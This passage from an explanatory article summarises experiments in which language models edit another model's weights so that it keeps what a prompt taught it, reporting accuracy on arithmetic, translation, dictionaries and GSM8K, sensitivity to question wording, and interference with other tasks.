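4. Add the vector and matrix to the layer's weights, and repeat with more examples if necessary.

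Mazzawi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B:

| | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with changed weights and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Invented dictionary of 8 entries | 100 | 99 |
| Invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

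The arithmetic instructions needed only ten examples. Larger dictionaries were harder, probably because one fixed change had to hold more separate facts. On the task of rewriting offensive comments politely, the changed model removed as much toxicity as the prompted one, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions.

General habits may be easier to transfer into the weights than lists of facts. Skianis and Likas showed frontier models 16 worked mathematics problems and had them edit the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.8% to 59.1%, about the same as the original model's 59.0% when prompted to think step by step. The original model scored higher, at 67.4%, with the 16 problems in its prompt.

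Lessons stored in the weights can also depend on the exact wording of the question. Mazzawi and colleagues found that accuracy on the invented dictionaries dropped significantly when the questions followed a different template. Skianis and Likas saw the same problem on simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite. When they changed the question format, models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13%, while the original model with examples in its prompt scored 89%.

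Telling the editor which four wordings the test would use raised the average score on them from 32% to 78%. On five other wordings, the edited models scored only 20.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning did little better, at 17.1% to 29.8%, so the weakness isn't specific to edits made by a language model. The original model scored 79.9% with examples in its prompt, but those examples used the new wording, which gave it an advantage. Fine-tuning on more varied questions might also have helped, since these models learned from only 16 examples.

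Edits to the weights can also interfere with other tasks. After edits by Gemini 4 Argon, Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on the other five tasks fell by an average of 13 points, even with examples in the prompt. Two of these edits changed only 4,478 of the model's 494 million parameters. In another test, Gemini taught the model to add seven to any number with 100% accuracy, but the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 17 to 752,686.
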